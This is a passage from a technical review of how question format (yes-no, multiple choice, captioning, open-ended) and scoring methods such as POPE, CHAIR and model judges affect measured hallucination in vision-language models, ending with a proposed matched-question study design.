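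Length matters for similar reasons. Li and colleagues asked five models for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". With the second prompt, mPLUG-Owl's average response grew from 36 to 99 words, its CHAIR-I rose from 15% to 30%, and its CHAIR-S rose from 25% to 77%. MiniGPT-4's average response grew from 25 to 116 words. Its CHAIR-I rose only from 6.7% to 9.2%, but its CHAIR-S more than tripled, from 9.5% to 31.5%.

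CHAIR-S rises with description length even if a model is no more likely to invent each object. If each object mentioned has an independent 5% chance of being invented, a description with four objects has a 19% chance of containing at least one invented object (1 − 0.95⁴), and a description with 12 has a 46% chance. A yes-no answer can't add more objects, so a wordy model looks worse only on the description test.

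### Yes bias and wrong labels

A bias toward answering "yes" distorts scores on POPE, a yes-no test, but has no direct equivalent in free descriptions. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) found a high rate of "yes" answers even without the image.

This bias is hard to see in POPE's main score, F1. A model that always says "yes" has 100% recall and 50% precision, which gives an F1 of 66.7. On random objects, mPLUG-Owl said "yes" 96% of the time and scored an F1 of 68.1, although its accuracy was only 53%.

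The same problem weakens an argument for preferring POPE. Li and colleagues call it more stable than CHAIR because LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7 and 68.7 across four wordings of the question, while its CHAIR-I varied from 10.5% to 18.8% across four caption prompts. But LLaVA said "yes" to at least 95% of POPE's questions in their main results, so its F1 had little room to vary from the score for always saying "yes".

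Some of POPE's labels are also wrong or ambiguous. Neuhaus and Hein had two people relabel its photographs by consensus. Of the objects that POPE treats as present, 9.3% were absent and 13.8% were ambiguous. Of those it treats as absent, 1.7% were present and 4.3% were ambiguous. The original annotators had labelled parsley as broccoli, for instance, and missed people behind glass. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate*, found a plate labelled as a bowl, and a table that might or might not be a dining table because it had only a bag on it.

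A labeling error can affect one test and not the other. If annotators labeled parsley as broccoli, POPE marks a model wrong for correctly saying there is no broccoli, but CHAIR doesn't penalize a caption that leaves broccoli out. If annotators missed a person behind glass, CHAIR may count a correct mention of that person as a hallucination, while POPE's score is affected only if one of its questions asks about people. CHAIR also adds objects from five human captions to the official labels, so the two tests can have different correct answers for the same photograph.

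### The same video question in three formats

Using the same questions in every format removes many of these differences. *Dr.V* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,000 items about videos, each presented as a yes-no question, a multiple-choice question and a captioning task. The figures in brackets correct for guessing by dividing the accuracy above chance by the difference between a perfect score and chance, assuming chance rates of 50%, 25% and 25%.

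| Model | Yes-no | Multiple choice | Captioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | 79.5% (59%) | 69.4% (59%) | 62.5% (50%) |
| Qwen2-VL | 83.1% (66%) | 72.9% (64%) | 65.9% (55%) |
| GPT-4o | 86.5% (73%) | 77.2% (70%) | 72.1% (63%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.2% (76%) | 79.6% (73%) | 75.7% (68%) |

Yes-no questions were the easiest and captioning the hardest for all four models. Guessing explains most of the gap between yes-no and multiple choice, since correcting for it shrinks the gap from about 9 or 10 points to less than 4. Captioning remains 5 to 9 points behind multiple choice.

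However, the captioning task resembles a multiple-choice question with a writing task added. The model receives several sets of details, such as a person driving, showing, cleaning or closing a red car, and has to write a caption from the correct set, so it has little choice about what to mention, unlike in a free description. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, grades the captions.

Matching the questions affected which format had the highest scores. In the full benchmark, where the formats use different questions, all four models scored highest on multiple choice rather than yes-no.

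The results show which format is harder, but not which one makes the model rely more on the video, because *Dr.V* doesn't report a test without the videos. A model could score 88% on yes-no questions and 76% on captioning and still depend on the video equally in all three formats, if removing the video reduced its accuracy to chance in each. The lower captioning score could come from choosing the wrong details, combining them badly or wording them in a way the grader rejects.

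### Fixes that help in one format

Some methods that reduce hallucination in descriptions don't improve yes-no answers, or even make them worse. Kaul and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 to begin its answers by listing objects in the image, with their rough positions, and naming some that were absent. When they tested the model without asking for the list, its THRONE score for descriptions rose from 66.8 to 78.6, but its POPE F1 for yes-no answers fell from 86.1 to 84.8.

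The POPE score fell because the model denied more objects that were present, which lowered recall from 90.8% to 86.4%. Precision rose slightly, from 81.9% to 83.2%, and the share of absent objects that got a "yes" fell from about 20% to 17%. In descriptions, recall rose from 56.4% to 76.1%, so much of the improvement there came from mentioning more of the objects present. This is unsurprising, since the training lists used COCO's own object labels. When the model wrote the list before answering, both scores were higher than the original ones, at 84.1 on THRONE and 86.7 on POPE.

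Si and colleagues found other splits when they tested several methods that need no training. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) compares predictions for the real image with those for a distorted one. Self-introspective decoding (SID) makes a similar comparison with a version that keeps only image tokens with low attention. Their own method, VPFC, strengthens the evidence around the centre of the most-attended regions. These regions tend to cluster on an object that is present and scatter when it is absent, so the centre then often falls on an area that counts against the object. The results for LLaVA-1.5 were:

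| Method | POPE accuracy, random | POPE accuracy, adversarial | CHAIR-S (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 83.6% | 50.2% |
| VCD | 88.4% | 79.3% | 54.8% |
| SID | 87.5% | 80.9% | 49.2% |
| VPFC | 89.8% | 85.8% | 46.8% |

SID made adversarial yes-no answers worse but improved descriptions, though only in five of 500 cases, which could be chance. VCD raised accuracy on POPE's random and popular sets but lowered it on the adversarial set, and it made descriptions worse. On POPE it reduced omissions but increased fabrications, which lowered accuracy most on the adversarial set, where fabrications are much more common. VCD would therefore look helpful in a study that reported only POPE's random set and harmful in one that reported only CHAIR.

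Yes-no and description scores sometimes improve or worsen together. VPFC improved all three scores. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* trained LLaVA-1.5 on detailed descriptions by Qwen3-VL-8B, a stronger model, and hallucination got worse on both POPE and a description test. The researchers suggest that the weaker model learned to mention details it couldn't see.

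### Do newer models still disagree?

The evidence on current models is thin because recent studies rely heavily on old ones. The 2026 experiment in which a model denied details it had made up used LLaVA-1.5. Si and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, both from 2023. The four models in *Dr.V* are from 2024, and they ranked in the same order on all three question formats. But these models differ widely in ability, which makes the formats more likely to give the same ranking, and they didn't write free descriptions.

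POPE has also become a poor test for newer models. The 17 open-weight models that Neuhaus and Hein tested had F1 scores between 85.7 and 90.1, and correcting the labels changed the models' order. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth, and InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. The order also depended on the choice of absent objects. With the original labels, InternVL2.5-26B came first on random objects and ninth on adversarial ones, so rankings can disagree even when every question is yes-no.

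Wrong labels also limit how high a good model can score. Based on the relabelling figures, a model that answered every question correctly would get an F1 of about 94 on the original POPE if the labels matched its answers in all the ambiguous cases, and about 89 if they matched in half. Qwen3-VL-8B already scores 88.9, only three points above LLaVA-1.5. A low correlation between POPE and a description test could now be due largely to label errors and the small differences between models' scores. Neuhaus and Hein recommend adding tests with harder absent objects, such as DASH-B.

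## What goes wrong when a study uses one question type?

A study that asks only yes-no questions can measure yes-no accuracy well, but it goes wrong when it draws conclusions from that accuracy about how well a model sees, which model is best or whether a fix works. Those conclusions depend on how the model would answer questions about the same facts in another format.

### Four faulty inferences

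A model can score well on yes-no questions without perceiving the image accurately. Suppose it mistakes a light blue helmet for a green one. Asked "Is the helmet red?", it answers "no" and gets full credit. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways...* (Song, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) measured the same effect in text, giving language models 300 school maths problems both as short-answer questions and as true-or-false questions about a proposed answer. GPT-3.5 rejected 97% of the wrong proposals, but its reasoning was right in only 79% of those cases, and it solved only 80% of the problems in short-answer form. Gemma 7B accepted 98% of the right proposals but rejected only 10% of the wrong ones, so it would have scored about 98% on a test where the right answer was always "true".

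A model can get a low score on open-ended questions even when it perceives the image correctly. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (Ye, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly read "Air France" on a jet. The benchmark marked it wrong because the official answer was "Airfrance".

A ranking from one format may not hold in another. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* ranked seven models by multiple-choice and by open-ended accuracy. Kendall's τ between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.09 on one dataset, 0.52 on another and 0.67 on a third. With only seven models, these estimates are imprecise, and even 0.52 could arise by chance, as could the correlation of 0.2 between THRONE and POPE.

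Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, found that changing the question format reversed the ranking of two systems on 868 questions about video quality. An agent that inspects videos in steps beat Gemini 3.6 Flash by 3 points when the questions were multiple-choice. When they were open-ended, the agent trailed by 8 points according to one model judge and 9 according to another.

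The last inference is from a fix that works in one format to a general fix. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which raised yes-no scores on some POPE questions but made descriptions worse, turns out not to be much of a fix even for yes-no questions. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, tested it on LLaVA-1.5. Half of POPE's right answers are "yes", so the published figures also give the sensitivity d′ and the criterion c:

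| POPE questions | "Yes" rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs, random absent objects | 39% → 46% | 87.1% → 88.6% | 2.75 → 2.46 | +0.66 → +0.19 |
| GQA photographs, adversarial absent objects | 54% → 63% | 80.9% → 78.0% | 1.77 → 1.74 | −0.15 → −0.49 |

VCD made the model answer "yes" more often, which helped where the model had tended to answer "no" and hurt where it had tended to answer "yes". Sensitivity didn't rise in either case. The model mostly answers "no" when given the distorted image, so subtracting that prediction makes "yes" more likely. Yin and colleagues got similar gains just by adding an instruction to answer "yes" if possible. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) found that replacing the contrast with random noise left benchmark scores unchanged or improved them.

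### Variation within one format

Small choices within a format can change scores by as much as the format effects researchers want to measure. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* combined four sets of option labels (such as A/B/C/D and 1/2/3/4), four ways of punctuating the label and three separators between options to produce 48 layouts of the same question. It tested seven open-weight models on five datasets, rotating the options to cancel out position bias.

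LLaVA-OneVision scored 90% on A-OKVQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, when the options were labelled in the style "A." and separated by commas. It scored 42% when they were labelled in the style "(a)" and separated by line breaks, which is the dataset's standard layout. The researchers attribute such drops partly to the tokenizer, which can merge a bracket and a letter into one token, so that the model never receives the letter on its own.

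But much of this drop comes from invalid answers. The scoring accepts only the bare label, so "A)" counts as wrong, and with the standard layout LLaVA-OneVision gave a valid label only 47% of the time. Those labels were correct 89% of the time. The researchers conclude that failures to follow instructions play only a minor role overall, but such failures explain nearly all of the worst drops. Other drops occur because the model chooses different options. With Roman numerals and line breaks, the same model gave valid labels 99% of the time and still scored only 60%.

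More typical differences are smaller but still matter. On V\*, which tests small details, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored between 72.7% and 81.7% depending on the layout, and it beat the 32-billion-parameter version in 7 of the 48 layouts. GPT-5.2-mini ranged from 67.6% to 71.8%. By comparison, *Tinted Frames* raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on V\* by 1.6 to 2.9 points by steering its attention. A before-and-after comparison can keep the layout fixed, but there is no neutral layout for comparing multiple-choice with open-ended questions.

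Some newer models are much less sensitive to the layout of the options. When Piercy and colleagues shuffled the options or replaced the letters with digits, Gemini 3.6 Flash's accuracy changed by at most 1.3 points on any of six video benchmarks. They didn't try all 48 layouts, but such stable results suggest that the drastic accuracy drops in older models are a poor guide to current ones.

*DARE* (Sterz, Pfeiffer and Vulić, 2025) varied the answer format and the wording of the instructions. It tested GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Flash, LLaVA 1.6 and Idefics2 on counting, spatial order, common sense, culture and "trick" questions, which target mistakes that GPT-4 and Gemini made when describing images. Idefics2 scored between 47% and 79%, depending on the category, when it answered in plain text, but zero in every category when asked to answer in JSON, a structured format for software. Gemini did slightly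 better in JSON than in plain text in most categories. Across three wordings of the instructions, Gemini averaged 71.6% on spatial order, with a standard deviation of 11 points.

Sterz and colleagues also gave each question three different sets of options and counted it as right only if the model answered correctly all three times. In one test, LLaVA's accuracy on counting questions fell from 45.2% to 11.6%. Some fall is inevitable with this stricter measure. If LLaVA knew some answers and guessed the rest from four options, a score of 45.2% would mean it knew about 27%, and it would get about 28% of the questions right all three times. If its three answers were independent, it would get 9%. The actual 11.6% is much closer to 9%, so whether LLaVA was right depended heavily on which options it saw, even though the correct number stayed the same.

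Rewording a question can also lower a model's score, whether the question is closed or open. In *Analyzing the Sensitivity of Vision Language Models in Visual Question Answering*, Shah, Balaji and colleagues (2025) took 500 questions with yes-no or numerical answers and 500 with other open-ended answers. They had three models reword each question by adding unnecessary visual or spatial details, and used people's answers to check that the right answer hadn't changed. The table gives each tested model's average drop in score across the six sets of reworded questions.

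| Model | Yes-no and numerical answers | Other open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.9% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8.6% | 5.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.8% | 6.7% |

Neither group was consistently more sensitive. The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the first measures accuracy and the second is GPT-4o's rating of how closely the answers matched people's. The added details also make the questions harder to read, so the drops may be larger than for ordinary paraphrases.

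Even the wording of an instruction to answer briefly can change the result. Ye, Niu and colleagues tried seven harmless variants of "give a short exact answer". On average, each variant changed whether an answer was marked correct for 1.8% to 29.4% of questions, depending on the benchmark and which of two models they tested.

### The case for closed questions

Grading open-ended answers requires a rule for comparing strings or a judge. Both introduce errors, which can be larger than most of the format effects reported so far. Multiple-choice answers only need to be matched to a key, so anyone can easily repeat the scoring later.

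*Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 32% under VQAv2's official string-matching rules and 88% after people corrected the scoring. The paper attributes about 66% of the model's apparent errors to the scoring, but correcting those would raise the score only to about 77%, so the figures aren't quite consistent. By either figure, the rules rejected a large share of the right answers. Across 12 models, the ranking by string matching had a correlation of only 0.09 with the ranking by a judge that closely agreed with people.

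Exact matching does less damage when models keep their answers short. Ye, Niu and colleagues told six models to answer in a single word or phrase and then used a language model to recheck the answers that six benchmarks had marked wrong:

| Benchmark | Share of "errors" that were acceptable | Points added by correcting them |
|---|---|---|
| ST-VQA (text in photographs) | 28% to 48% | 7.5 to 10.8 |
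| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 21% to 32% | 3.4 to 6.1 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 19% to 46% | 1.4 to 2.9 |
| ChartQA (machine-written questions about charts) | 0% to 4% | 0.0 to 0.5 |

These figures are for the four open-weight models. Their ranking changed little after the correction, with two adjacent models swapping places on each of two benchmarks. But the size of the correction depends on the kind of answer, since a number can be written in fewer ways than the text on a sign. So a study that compares closed and open questions could find a ten-point "format effect" on signs and none on charts, purely because of the scoring.

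Using a language model as the judge solves the synonym problem but creates others. When Piercy and colleagues had two models judge the same free-text answers, the accuracies differed by up to 11.9 points. Repeating the scoring wouldn't reveal this disagreement, because each judge was almost perfectly consistent when it repeated the task. Scores can also change when the judge is updated. Zhang, Su and colleagues found that a newer version of GPT-4o gave the same answers scores 6% higher than the previous version did, although both versions ranked 12 models in the same order.

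Judges can be too strict or too lenient. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports 66 strict errors and 5 lenient ones in 624 answers to text questions, mostly because the list of accepted answers was incomplete. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which uses Brazilian entrance exams, the judge agreed with two human graders on 89.5% and 87.0% of decisions, while the humans agreed with each other on 94.5%. Most of the judge's errors were lenient. Errors that lean one way distort a comparison of formats because they shift the open-ended score but not the closed one. Adding a second judge gives only limited help, since in *CulturalRiddles* (2026) the judges shared about two thirds of their errors.

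Vague answers are a particular weakness of open-ended questions. In *CHIRP* (2025), one question is who is wearing the helmet, and the reference answer is the batter. LLaVA-1.5 answered "the player". String matching rejected this answer, but the language model used for grading accepted it, even though every person on a baseball field may be a player. A multiple-choice question listing the batter, the catcher and the umpire would have forced LLaVA-1.5 to be specific.

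Judges can have rules against vague answers. *VISTAQA* (2026) tells its judge to reject those that are "overly vague", and *ReVision* (2026) describes a judge that requires an answer at least as specific as the reference. But extra detail can be wrong. The judge's instructions in *SIEVES* (2026) include an example in which "blue pullover" counts as correct for "sweater", and a judge that never sees the image can't check the color.

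### How far does validation answer this?

These problems rule out exact matching and unchecked judges, but researchers can measure a judge's errors by having people score a sample of the answers it judged. Ye, Niu and colleagues did this for 570 answers that the benchmarks had marked wrong. People agreed with 97.6% of the judge's acceptances, and the judge accepted 95.5% of the answers that people accepted. *AQuA* (2026) checked 400 of GPT-5-mini's judgments and found six errors. Even the judge that Zhang, Su and colleagues used on VQAv2 had an agreement of 0.95 with people, which weakens their argument for abandoning open-ended questions.

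A validated sample also allows a correction. If the judge accepts a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong ones, and gives the model a score of p, the true accuracy is

(p − b) / (a − b).

If the judge accepts 95% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones, a score of 50% corresponds to a true accuracy of 51%. If it accepts only 85% of right answers and the same 3% of wrong ones, the true accuracy is 57%, and the uncorrected score would make open-ended questions look seven points harder than they are.

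However, the human-scored sample has to be large enough to detect the format effect. With 400 answers, half of them right, the corrected score in the first case would still be uncertain by about two points in either direction, so the study could detect a ten-point effect but not a two-point one. The sample must also cover every model in the study, because a judge that accurately scores answers in one model's style may score another's wrongly.

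The scoring of closed questions needs checking too. Piercy and colleagues found that one benchmark's official scorer gave a model 17.3% on a run without the video, while a scorer that accepted letters in brackets gave it 50.8%. They also relabelled LVBench, a multiple-choice test on long videos, and corrected 20.5% of its answer key.

One proposed compromise for video agents is to let the agent search the video knowing only the question, and to show it the options only when it has to give its final answer. In all 18 comparisons, accuracy was within 3.4 points of ordinary multiple choice, so the options helped mainly with the final answer and hardly at all with deciding what to watch. The compromise keeps the simple scoring of multiple choice and prevents the options from guiding the search, although the agent can still eliminate options at the end.

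### A study design that compares the formats

A study could avoid most of these problems by using the same 1,000 facts in every format:

1. Choose facts with short, clear answers, without looking at which ones a model gets right. Selecting on correct answers in one format was the problem with the inconsistency test in *Tinted Frames*.
2. Write each fact as a yes-no, a four-option and an open-ended question. Make "no" the right answer to half of the yes-no questions, and take their false candidates from the wrong options in the multiple-choice version. Write two wordings of each question and fix the layouts in advance, so that the study can compare variation within a format with variation between formats.
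3. Have two people check every version against the image. If one version fails, drop the fact from all three formats. Models are a poor substitute here. In *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), people judged 15.7% of a sample of 127 questions to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 2.6% for GPT-5.4 and 10.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The sample deliberately included many suspect questions, so the gap matters more than the rates.
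4. Run every question with and without the image. Shuffle the options, and count invalid answers separately from wrong ones.
5. Correct each format's scores for chance, or for the constant-answer baseline if that is higher.
6. Make counterfactual image pairs for as many facts as possible, and record changed answers as well as pair accuracy.
7. Give the judge a list of accepted answers and have people score a random sample from every model, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Kołos and colleagues inspected graded answers by hand and added acceptable ones that their list had missed.
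8. Count the items that switch from right to wrong and from wrong to right, and use statistics for paired data. If several questions share an image, resample images instead of questions, as Piercy and colleagues did with videos.

Anyone testing a fix would run all of this before and after applying it. The human checks would be the main expense, since 1,000 facts in three formats and two wordings make 6,000 questions.

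### Why switches must count in both directions

In this invented example, a model answers 1,000 matched questions in open-ended and four-option form:

| | Right in multiple choice | Wrong in multiple choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in open-ended form | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Wrong in open-ended form | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Of the 600 correct open-ended answers, 60 (10%) become wrong in multiple choice, so a researcher who starts with those 600 might conclude that options lower the model's accuracy. Of the 700 correct multiple-choice answers, 160 (23%) become wrong in open-ended form, so a researcher who starts there might conclude that options raise it. Both counts are correct, but each leaves out the answers that change from wrong to correct.

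Counting both directions shows that accuracy is 10 points higher in multiple choice. McNemar's test, which Shah and colleagues used for their yes-no and numerical questions, checks whether such a difference could be chance by comparing the two kinds of switch:

(60 − 160)² / (60 + 160) = 45.5.

Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so this difference is almost certainly real, but guessing among four options accounts for all of it. Corrected for chance, the multiple-choice score is (70 − 25) / 75, or 60%, the same as the open-ended score. The 95% interval for the corrected difference is about ±3.4 points, so a small format effect is still possible.

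The 60 losses don't need a special explanation either if the model's answers change as often within a format. The second wording of the open-ended questions tests this. If about 60 of the 600 right answers also become wrong with that wording, changing the format causes no more losses than rewording the question.

All of this concerns accuracy. To compare image reliance, the study would use chance-corrected retention from the runs without the image. Even with 1,000 matched questions, a small difference in retention could be noise. The counterfactual pairs would give clearer evidence if the answer followed the image noticeably more often in one format than the other.
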